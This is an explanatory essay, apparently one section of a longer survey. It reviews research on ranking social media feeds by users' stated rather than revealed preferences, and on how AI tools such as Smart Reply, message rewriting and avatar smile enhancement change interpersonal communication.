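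Milli and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than these other biases. If so, we can't simply match divisive content to the impulsive self and harmless content to the reflective self in the two-selves model, because the reflective self can be partisan too.

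Their feed was a rough trial, though. It could draw on just twenty tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so there may have been no civil tweets from the other side to show. When the researchers broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility towards the out-group, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more of their own side. That version combines users' reported preferences with a judgement about what is good for society.

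### Why engagement data lean towards impulse

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that clicks don't mix impulsive and considered choices in fair proportion. If they did, a platform could perhaps average out the difference with enough data. Lerman uses "functional misalignment" for a mismatch between the behaviour that systems learn to predict and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. The system works as designed, so the fault is in the objective its designers chose.

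She first explains that fast emotional reactions are easier for a model trained on clicks to predict than considered judgements, because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A company that rewards accurate prediction will therefore get a model that relies on these reactions. Crowded feeds make this worse, because people with too much to read use mental shortcuts, which make their behaviour even more predictable.

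Feedback also compounds the bias, because what the system shows people affects what they do next, and their actions become its next training data. Across millions of users, small early advantages can then grow into large ones. Lerman's clearest example is the MusicLab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants saw songs by unknown artists, sorted by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs took most of the downloads, but which songs did well varied widely between groups that had started out identical, and a separate measure of the songs' quality was a poor guide to their success, since the download counts partly reflected which songs had happened to be near the top.

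Lerman concludes that more data about clicks won't close the gap between what people click on and what they want, because the platform would only be collecting more of the wrong signal. More accurate predictions could even widen the gap. Publishing the ranking formula, as X has done, doesn't change what the formula rewards.

Her paper offers a framework that ties together earlier research, including the Twitter audit, but contains no new data. The step about predictability is plausible but needs testing on real ranking models, for instance by comparing how well they predict impulsive and considered actions. She also uses the same mechanism to explain problems as different as political polarisation and eating disorders, though she acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health. The narrower claim that behaviour is a biased sample of what people want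 doesn't depend on the rest of her argument.

### Whether people's answers are any better

To call behaviour biased, one needs something to compare it with, and so far that has been what people say or what their reflective selves would choose. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, and they are open about doing so. But survey answers may be aspirational. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants fewer angry political posts may be describing the reader she would like to be. It costs her nothing to say so, whereas reading a post costs her time. A gap between the two measures shows that at least one of them is off, but it doesn't show which. (Some defenders of revealed preference add that a platform has no business overruling people's choices for their own good.)

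Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to make the answers harder to fake. They began with a two-part survey of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, giving more coins to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. Because the coins were limited, participants couldn't simply approve of everything worthy. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, but they didn't engage with those sources any more than with the low-quality ones.

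The test for whether someone had a gap was fairly loose. It counted anyone who engaged with a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each 1.25, so a person who gave a post one coin had hardly rejected it. Kim and colleagues also left out four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview those who did, so we can't use their final sample of 20 to estimate how common such gaps are.

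In Kim and colleagues' interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They then saw the same posts ranked by the engagement each had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants placed more trustworthy sources near the top, and most found their own feeds more satisfying. Their feeds also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, unlike the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings.

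That contrast may come from the task. The researchers deliberately included posts from across the political spectrum, and participants were choosing for an invented person. This spares participants the embarrassment of admitting to their own tastes, but it also changes the question from what they want to what someone else ought to see. They may therefore have placed fact-checks higher than they would in their own feeds.

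Four of the 20 participants built something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company would want people to stay as long as possible. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. So people can sincerely state a preference and still not get the feed they have in mind. Some participants also doubted that users have settled preferences at all, and one pointed out that a person may feel liberal on some days and not on others.

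Other evidence can help decide between the two measures. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a time seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. This is hard to explain if the time they had spent there showed what they most wanted. A platform can also ask people about the session they have just finished, which leaves less room for wishful answers than asking about an ideal feed. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop viewing.

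Some kinds of behaviour are more informative than others. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app each day, the feed may be keeping some people on the app longer while discouraging others from opening it. Platforms can also learn from how people respond to a suggested break. A person who is still interested will carry on afterwards, but someone continuing only on impulse has a chance to leave. If many people leave at that point, or if more of them switch on break reminders as the platform tunes its feed for engagement, that suggests they didn't want the longer sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that a designer has to start with an assumption about how breaks affect people, because the data alone can't provide one.

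## How a system can be built around what users say they want

If a platform can't tell from a user's behaviour what she wants from her feed, it can ask her. But a ranking system needs a score for every candidate post each time she opens the app, which on X means a few thousand posts, and she might be willing to give her opinion on five. The platform therefore has to score many posts using only a few statements from her. Methods differ in what they require the user to say and in how they turn her statements into scores.

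### Asking about single posts

The method that changes an existing platform least is to survey users about individual posts. Now and then the app shows a question under a post, such as "Is this worth your time?" A model learns to predict the answers, just as it learns to predict likes, and the platform uses the predictions to score all the posts it never asked about. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe this as one of the ways platforms have begun to rank on something besides engagement. It adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

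$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a P(a) + w_s P(\text{yes})$$

Here $P(\text{yes})$ is the predicted probability that the user would call the post worth her time, and $w_s$ is the weight the company gives that answer. With X's August weights, the gentle post in the quarrel scored 0.10 and the furious one 0.17. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of a yes for the gentle post and 30% for the furious one. If $w_s$ is 0.5, the gentle post ranks higher, by 0.40 to 0.32. If $w_s$ is 0.1, the furious post still ranks higher, by 0.20 to 0.16, as it did without the survey. The company still has to decide how much people's answers should count.

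A platform that ranks posts by what users say they want has few answers to work with. The feed that Milli and colleagues built in their Twitter audit used each participant's actual ratings, but a platform has to predict nearly all of them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Compass* that surveys inside a feed are typically too sparse, and the answers too general, to model what one person wants.

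Buttons such as "not interested" are always available, but their meaning is unclear. Someone who presses one on her cousin's post about a football match may be tired of football, of the cousin or of repeated posts about the same match. Users don't know what the system infers either, so some rewatch videos on purpose to show that they like them.

### Treating value as hidden

A platform could instead keep its behavioural data and change how it interprets them. Smitha Milli, who led the Twitter audit, proposed this with Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). They drew on measurement theory, which psychologists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. A platform can't directly observe whether a user values a post either, but her actions are evidence about it, and some are much better evidence than others.

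Suppose users value half of the posts they see. They like 10% of the posts they value and 1% of the rest, so a like raises the probability that a user values the post from 50% to 91%. They open the replies on 6% of the posts they value and 5% of the rest, so opening the replies raises it only to 55%. In general, if $V$ is 1 when the user values the post and 0 when she doesn't, and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ are her actions, then:

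$$\frac{P(V=1 \mid b)}{P(V=0 \mid b)} = \frac{P(V=1)}{P(V=0)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(b_i \mid V=1)}{P(b_i \mid V=0)}$$

This simple version treats each action as separate evidence, while the model for Twitter also allowed some actions to depend on others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the result looks much like X's formula, but each action's weight depends on how well it separates valued posts from the rest. A reply would count for 27 times as much as a like only if it were that much more informative.

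These rates can't be counted directly, because nobody knows which posts users valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt instead estimate them using an anchor, an action whose meaning the designer assumes. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button. If people press it only on posts they don't value, then those posts are a sample of unvalued posts, and the rate at which users like them shows how often users like posts they don't value. The model can then compare that rate with the rate across all posts.

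The model's estimates therefore depend heavily on one button. If the people who press it are unusual, or press it mainly on one kind of post, the model will apply their idea of value to everyone. No one can check the estimates against users' real valuations, because the method assumes those can't be observed. The researchers fitted their model to data from millions of users and then judged qualitatively whether it captured the kind of value they had in mind.

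### Letting users set the weights

In both methods, the company decides what goes into the formula. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users of X make that decision with 19 sliders. Each slider stands for one value, such as caring, tradition, achievement or pleasure, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz intended his list to cover the basic motives that people recognise across cultures, and mapped which values tend to conflict.

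A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rates from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expresses each value. The user sets each slider between −1 and 1, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k$$

where $w_k$ is the slider for value $k$ and $v_k$ is the post's rating. Suppose she sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about nursing a sick parent, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A post announcing a promotion, rated 1 and 6, scores −2. This is still a weighted sum, but the ratings describe the post itself, whereas X's predictions describe what she will do with it.

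GPT-4o's ratings seem good enough for the purpose. On 4,562 posts that people had already rated, they differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while individual raters differed from the consensus of the others by 1.07 points.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether users could tell that the ranking had worked. In March 2025, 141 people compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In July, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. So people can steer a feed by their values, but they find the effect harder to recognise when they adjust several values at once.

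The experiments measured whether people could recognise the feed, not whether they preferred it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the slider feeds and in X's feed, and concluded that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting posts by length would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's. The low correlation shows that the sliders change the feed a great deal, but we would need to know which feed people prefer before calling the change an improvement.

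Sliders also limit what a user can express. She can't ask for caring in political posts only, because each slider applies to all posts. And a post that attacks a value gets the same rating of 0 as a post that has nothing to do with that value. If she turns up tolerance, tolerant posts rise, but an intolerant post doesn't fall below an unrelated one, such as a recipe.

### Describing a feed in words

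Written instructions are more flexible. El Malki and colleagues built a system called Bonsai for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds for its users. Suppose the sister writes, "Advice on looking after elderly parents, and some gardening, but no politics." Bonsai turns this into a feed in four steps:

1. A language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, along with lists of what to include and what to limit. She can edit all of these.
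2. The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours.
3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her instructions. Posts she would strongly prefer get at least 8, posts her instructions don't cover get 3 or 4, and posts she never wants to see get 0, which removes them.
4. The software orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions she chooses.

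Bonsai measures popularity by counting likes, replies and reposts, so it still takes engagement into account, but the user decides how much weight it gets.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system in the summer of 2025, for a median of 11 days. They discovered new posts, filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones and felt more in control. Building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. All but one were academics, who may be unusually willing to write down what they want from a feed, and the study had no comparison group. It shows that such a feed can work for some people, but not that most people would want one.

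The feeds didn't follow instructions perfectly either. When annotators compared a sample of posts with the corresponding instructions, they judged 70% relevant or better and 16% irrelevant. Another 7% were posts that should have been excluded under the instructions.

A user who doesn't want to write anything can subscribe to a feed somebody else made. Bluesky has tens of thousands of these, some with tens of thousands of users, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 feed makers, some of whom wrote their own software while others used ready-made tools. Subscribers get a feed that follows its maker's intent, which may only partly match their own.

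### Interviewing the user

People who write their own instructions tend to leave out things they care about, because they don't think of them until the wrong post appears. One participant in Popowski and colleagues' research asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. Another asked for news of "my community" without saying where that was.

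Popowski and colleagues call this the articulation gap. To close it, they had a chatbot interview people about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, the participant marked the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The chatbot wrote everything up as a specification, with examples of posts that deserved a high, middling or zero rating. A language model discarded posts on irrelevant topics, then rated the rest against the specification.

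All 400 participants in the main experiment began by describing a feed in their own words. The researchers then assigned them at random either to the interview or to a written list of things to consider, which they used to write a second description. Finally, each participant compared the feeds from the two descriptions, side by side and in random order.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred it | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
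|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the feeds based on an interview, compared with 50% in the feeds they had described unaided, and disliked 22% compared with 28%. A checklist covering similar topics did not help. Nearly three in ten of those interviewed still preferred the feed from their own first attempt. The study took place in one session, so it didn't test whether people would still like the feed a month later. Some may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

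An earlier version of the interview had mixed results. In a pilot study with 102 participants, people approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 60% in the feeds they had described unaided. But when they judged each feed as a whole, 40% of those interviewed preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the original. The chatbot tended to press for more detail, which obscured what people cared about most. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn, a short description that made positivity a priority by mentioning little else. After the interview, the specification was largely about high fashion, and the participant preferred the original feed because it was more positive.

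The researchers added the importance ratings after the pilot, but too much detail remained a problem. A participant who wanted posts about Star Wars got some posts that seemed unrelated, probably because too few of the 20,000 posts in the database were about Star Wars and also met all the other conditions.

Some wishes are about the whole feed. A person may want a little politics but not much, and a model that rates each post separately can't account for that. Other wishes are still too vague to describe. Popowski and colleagues point out that someone who asks for "funny posts" may be using the nearest phrase for something she hasn't yet worked out.

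An interviewer can help a user work out what she wants, but may also influence the answer. Participants often echoed the chatbot's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. The researchers accept that people partly construct their preferences during such a conversation. Interviewed participants also became harder to please, giving lower ratings to posts from their original feeds than the other group gave to theirs. The experiment can't show whether they discovered what they had wanted all along or the chatbot gave them standards they didn't have before.

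### Keeping up with changing aims

Even a perfect description goes out of date. The sister may want advice on caring for her mother this month and never want to see the subject again once her mother has recovered. Barua and colleagues add that platforms keep learning from behaviour, so a feed can drift from what a user asked for towards whatever she watches.

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube's short videos, designed to deal with both problems. The user lists what she wants to see more of or avoid, for example more science facts and fewer video games. As she scrolls, Compass compares the upcoming videos with her list. If it can't tell whether a video matches, it asks her and uses her answer to refine the list. If she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding games to the things to avoid.

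Compass can't change YouTube's ranking formula, so it changes the data that go into it. When fewer than 6% of a user's videos over 48 hours match something she wants more of, the extension searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's system responds to revealed preferences, so Compass in effect fakes some that match her stated ones. If that takes too long, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos she wants to avoid before they appear.

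Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version without the prompts or the continuous steering, and had to open a settings page to change their list or realign the feed.

| Average per participant | Compass | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
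| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes made to an existing preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

The last row means that the seven people with only a settings page made one change in total. One of them forgot the system was there. Asking users questions in the feed evidently gets answers that a settings page doesn't, with little extra effort for them, since both groups found their versions about equally easy to use.

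The Compass study was very small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections. Compass combined prompts with automatic steering, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Its users reported more control over their feeds but didn't rate their time as significantly better spent.

### When the ranking underneath still aims at engagement

Compass and the value sliders both work on a feed that the platform has already ranked for engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues drew on roughly 200 to 270 posts from each participant's "For You" feed. If X's software never retrieved a quiet post from an old friend, the sliders could not show it. Participants also found it harder to recognise feeds ranked by values such as novelty and independent action. The researchers suggest this may be because X's feed already selects for these values, so ranking by them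 changes less. Bonsai avoids the platform's ranking by fetching posts from sources the user has approved, which is easier on an open network like Bluesky than on X or YouTube.

A different danger is that an attempt to serve users' interests will give an engagement ranker better data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and they should go to sleep. It then randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked videos for this group as follows:

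$$\text{score} = f(\text{user, video, context}) + b$$

The function $f$ is the platform's normal engagement score. The bonus $b$ applied only to the reminders, and only until one had appeared in the user's feed. It made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee one. In a sample of 200,000 users, about 18% of the treatment group received at least one reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

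The campaign increased treated users' late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase in use to a change in the ranking system's estimates. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users would watch celebrities, so it rarely showed them any and got little evidence to correct the estimate. The reminders showed these users a celebrity, and their responses provided that evidence. Once the system had updated its estimates, it showed them more celebrity entertainment, which kept them watching. The lasting increase supports this explanation, because use should have fallen back after the bonus stopped if the reminders had only a temporary direct effect.

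The researchers call the change a correction because it brought the system's estimates closer to users' true preferences and improved the match between users and videos. But the system learned those preferences from engagement. If someone meant to sleep at two but watched comedians until three, the system would treat the extra hour as evidence of what she prefers, whether or not she was glad she stayed up. If the platform had scored videos by whether users went to bed, the same responses would have counted against showing celebrities at night.

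A platform could misuse any of the methods above by treating what users say as just another input for predicting engagement. A user who writes that she wants to stop watching gambling videos has also revealed what holds her attention. If the platform uses her words this way, telling it more clearly what she wants may leave her worse off.

### Power over one's own attention and other people's

All these systems are built for the person reading the feed, but the people who write posts have intentions too. Wojtowicz and colleagues define attentional agency as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's desires, goals and intentions. They measure it as "pull", and use "push" for the power to put things in front of other people.

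If $U$ is the value of a ranked list to the reader, as before, let $V$ be its value to someone who wants to influence what the reader sees. We calculate $V$ in the same way, with the same discount for lower positions. The platform chooses the order that makes $\lambda U + (1-\lambda)V$ as large as possible, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the reader counts. Then:

$$\text{Pull} = \frac{U_\lambda}{U_1} \qquad \text{Push} = \frac{V_\lambda}{V_0}$$

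$U_\lambda$ and $V_\lambda$ are the values the platform expects to deliver at its chosen $\lambda$. $U_1$ is the most it could deliver to the reader if it considered only him, and $V_0$ is the most it could deliver to the other person if it considered only her.

Suppose the brother's feed has three posts, worth 3, 2 and 1 to him. His sister's is the one worth 1, and she cares only about whether he sees it. The platform can put her post in any of three places, keeping the other two in his preferred order:

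| Position of her post | Pull (brother) | Push (sister) | The platform chooses this if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1.00 | 0.50 | above 1/2 |
| Second | 0.97 | 0.63 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| First | 0.82 | 1.00 | below 1/3 |

Moving her post up one place makes the order slightly worse for him, while moving it to the top makes it much worse. Both people can have a score of 1 if they want the same order, or if each is indifferent to what the other cares about. Better predictions don't necessarily benefit the reader, because the platform can also use them to help advertisers target him.

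Pull is only as good as the measure of value behind it. If the platform infers value from behaviour, a feed that a reader can't put down could get a perfect score. If it instead uses predicted survey answers, or ratings against the reader's written instructions, pull would measure how closely the feed follows the reader's intent. But the score would still leave out the sender. If the brother writes "no family arguments" in Bonsai, the system may give his sister's post a 0 and remove it, and she won't know why he never replied.

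## Systems that change a speaker's words, face or voice

A filter can remove the sister's post without regard to what she meant. Software that rewords her message or changes her expression on a video call needs some proxy for her meaning to do this well. An early and widely used email system relied on predicting what people usually write.

### How suggested replies work

Google launched Smart Reply in 2015 in its Inbox email app, where it suggested three short answers under some emails. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked and explains the design decisions unusually well. The technology is long out of date, but designers of newer tools still face those decisions.

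A small neural network first estimated whether the user was likely to answer the email from a phone. For about 11% of messages the estimate was high enough for the software to go on. A larger model then scored possible replies by how likely each one was, given the email:

$$P(r \mid o) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid o, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $o$ is the original email and $r_i$ is the $i$-th word of the reply. The model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, then multiplies these probabilities. If the four words of "I can do Tuesday" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the reply scores 0.03. Google trained the model on real emails and the answers people had sent, so a high score means that many people would have written something like this, whether or not this user wants to.

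Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) recounts that a prototype of its email reply tool suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. People write those words so often that they were a safe guess whenever the model was unsure. The engineers corrected for this by accounting for how common each reply is in general. The simplest way to do this is to divide a reply's probability given the email by its probability across all emails. Suppose "I love you" makes up 2% of replies to emails about meetings and 2% of all replies, so its ratio is 1. If "I can do Tuesday" makes up 1% of replies to emails about meetings but only 0.01% of all replies, its ratio is 100, so it now ranks first.

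The prototype also tended to offer the same answer three times in different words. Kannan and colleagues therefore grouped possible replies by purpose, such as thanking someone or declining an invitation, and had people check the groups. The software went down the list from the highest-scoring reply and skipped any reply whose group it had already used.

That left too many positive replies. For the question "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", all ten top-scoring replies accepted. The designers thought this reflected the style of email, in which people say yes more often and tend to soften refusals. They still wanted to give users "a real choice", so they added a rule. If at least one of the top two suggestions was clearly positive and none of the top three was negative, the software searched again among only negative replies and put the best one in third place. The final suggestions for the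 meeting were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". A similar rule added a positive reply when all the suggestions were negative. Google's next version, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), kept both rules.

If the sister emails her brother to ask whether he can take next weekend, this rule gives him a refusal he can send with one tap instead of having to type one. Neither design is neutral, but the rule at least stops the software from steering him towards yes because most people say yes.

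The software could suggest only replies that Google had prepared in advance, and the designers excluded anything rude or too familiar. They give "Leave me alone" as an example. This is a sensible precaution for a tool that people use to write to their employers, but it means the tool can't help a user who wants to be rude.

Newer assistants draft whole messages or rewrite what the user has typed, as WhatsApp's writing tool does, instead of relying on a fixed list. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared suggestions for whole emails with suggestions for single sentences. People given whole emails became editors and finished faster, while those given sentences felt more in charge and wrote more original content. An editor can easily correct a wrong date, but it is harder for her to notice that a draft leaves out something she would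 have thought of if she had written it herself.

### When people accept suggestions that miss their meaning

Kannan and colleagues call the share of messages for which people used Smart Reply their "most important end-to-end metric". It was 10% of replies sent from phones. The share is easy to measure and clearly related to usefulness, since people are unlikely to tap a suggestion unrelated to what they want to say. When the designers switched off the steps that made the suggestions varied, clicks fell by about 7.5%, so in this case the design that gave users more choice also got more clicks.

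But a user who accepts a suggestion has shown only that she would rather send it than write her own. Suppose that typing a reply costs her 5 units of effort and tapping a suggestion costs 1. She'll put up with a suggestion that isn't quite right as long as the mismatch bothers her by less than 4. Now compare two tools over 100 emails:

| | Precise tool | Vague tool |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with a suggestion worth sending | 10 | 40 |
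| How much each mismatch bothers her | 0 | 3 |
| Suggestions accepted | 10% | 40% |
| Benefit to her per accepted suggestion | 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 |
| Total benefit to her | 40 | 40 |
| Messages that aren't what she meant | 0 | 40 |

The vague tool scores four times as high on the company's measure but is no better for her. Her recipients are worse off, because they get 40 slightly wrong messages and save no typing. If she underestimates the harm of each mismatch, and it is really 4.5, the vague tool leaves her worse off too.

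Acceptance can even rise without any change to the suggestions. If she moves from a laptop to a phone, typing costs more, so she accepts replies she would have rejected at her desk. The measure is good at exposing useless suggestions. It can't distinguish a reply that says what she meant from one that is just about good enough to send. (Nor does it register suggestions that change the writer's own opinion, which she may accept quite happily.)

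### What smart replies do to a conversation

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how suggested replies affect both people in a conversation. They built a messaging app that used Google's reply suggestions and recruited 219 pairs of online workers to discuss a policy issue. They randomly gave the suggestions to both people, one of them or neither. Participants could not tell whether a message they received was a suggestion. The conversations averaged about seven minutes and 21 messages.

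Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. After the conversation, each participant rated the other person and guessed how often that person had used smart replies.

The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner, and the less close they felt. But greater actual use led people to rate their partners as more cooperative and feel closer to them. Participants were bad at telling how much their partners used smart replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so differences in actual use account for about 5% of the differences in suspicion.

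The evidence for the effect of using smart replies is stronger than the evidence for the effect of suspecting their use. Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned access to smart replies, so they could estimate the effect of use by comparing people whose partners had access with people whose partners didn't. Researchers can't randomly assign suspicion in this way. People may rate their partner lower because they suspect a machine, but they may also suspect a machine because the partner already seems cold.

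Google's suggestions had a good effect partly because they were cheerful. In a second experiment, 291 pairs had either Google's suggestions, a set other people had rated as positive, a set rated as negative, or none. Conversations with the negative set were more negative than those with Google's or the positive set, which had similar effects. However, conversations with Google's suggestions weren't significantly more positive than those with no suggestions.

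It is less clear whether the suggestions also change what people type themselves. In the first experiment, people whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positively, even after the researchers excluded smart replies from the analysis. In the second, excluding them removed nearly all the difference between the groups. The safer conclusion is that a conversation takes on the tone of the suggestions people send.

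The participants were strangers with nothing at stake, using short stock replies. A brother may be better at noticing when his sister doesn't sound like herself. Still, the experiment suggests an awkward incentive for a company that wants people to keep using its suggestions. If using them helps and being suspected of it does harm, the company has a reason to keep recipients from finding out that a reply was suggested.

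### What recipients make of an AI label

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens when recipients do find out that AI helped write a message. They asked people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sends a message. Depending on the version, John thanks them, apologises, boasts or blames them. Half of the participants saw a label saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written all the messages, so any difference between the two groups comes from the label. In the main study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

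| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem clearly less warm when he thanked or apologised. The differences for boasts and blame were small and could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues interpret this to mean that an apology is weaker evidence about the person who makes it if a machine may have supplied the words. By the same reasoning, harsh words should count less against someone who had help with them.

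The first half of that explanation has better support. In a smaller study, Khadpe and colleagues asked 119 people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did, and turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way. The label moved the apology's score from 0.75 to 0.50 and the blame's from 0.39 to 0.50. When the researchers tested the two changes separately, only the one for the apology was statistically significant. The studies show that the label doesn't make an accuser look worse, but they don't establish that it makes him look better.

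When asked why John had used AI, most participants gave fairly kind reasons. About half of the reasons were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 suggested he didn't care about the other person. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to the AI itself than to the idea of someone handing over the personal effort. Some of John's critics did object for that reason, but laziness came up only 11 times.

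The sister's furious message is a clear case of blame, so a label would probably do her little harm, and she might not mind if her brother took the message less personally. A label would matter more if she apologised the next day, because an apology labelled as AI-assisted could persuade him less than a clumsy one she wrote herself. If she uses a tool that adds no label, such as WhatsApp's, he'll take the wording as evidence about her, whether or not he should.

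### Losing the writer's style

A rewritten message can keep its meaning but no longer sound like its author. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured this with software that identifies writers by their style. They trained it on each author's earlier writing and tested it on unseen messages, both as written and after an AI assistant had rewritten them "for clarity and professionalism". They call the drop in accuracy the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's habitual way of using language). The table shows how often a model built to pick up style identified the right author.

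| Writing | Authors | Original | Rewritten | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

Rewriting the news articles barely reduced the software's accuracy, because each journalist covers one subject and could still be identified by topic. In blogs and emails, rewriting removed most of what made an author identifiable while keeping the meaning close to the original. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but with rewritten posts accuracy levelled off at about half, even as more posts were added.

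Light correction of grammar and spelling did much less damage. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice helped with surface features, such as characteristic words, but most of the deeper loss remained. Malik and Awan ran their main tests on a small open model and found similar losses from heavy rewriting with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini Flash. All three models are weaker than current assistants, which may be better at preserving an author's voice when asked.

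Even if a program can't recognise a writer after a rewrite, her family might. Her brother knows what she calls their mother, what they argued about at Christmas and how she sounds when she's tired, and a rewrite may keep some of those clues. Whether losing her style counts as a failure also depends on what she was trying to do. Someone reporting misconduct at work may be glad that a rewrite hides who wrote it.

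### Changing a smile during a conversation

In text, the sender can read the new version before it goes out, but during a call there's no time for that. Oh, Bailenson and colleagues (2016), in *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, had pairs of students who didn't know each other talk through avatars, cartoon-like figures that copied their facial movements. Some pairs saw each other's true smiles. For others, the software multiplied the strength of each smile by 1.5, so a slight smile became clearer and a straight face stayed straight. In a third group, the avatars wore a fixed, faint smile and only opened and closed their mouths. Participants saw their partner's avatar but never their own.

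The analysis covered 145 people. Those with enhanced smiles were in a better mood afterwards than those with true smiles (2.95 compared with 2.57 on a five-point scale) and had a stronger sense of being with another person (4.95 compared with 4.50 out of seven). They also used more positive words to describe the experience. They liked their partners slightly more, but this difference could have been chance. When Oh and colleagues asked what the study was about, only four people, all in the enhanced group, gave answers suggesting they had noticed anything, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

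The study detected no benefit on these measures from true smiles over avatars that just opened and closed their mouths, and people enjoyed the exaggerated smiles more. This suggests that faithful transmission does not always feel better to users. However, the avatars were crude, and participants could hear each other's real voices, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

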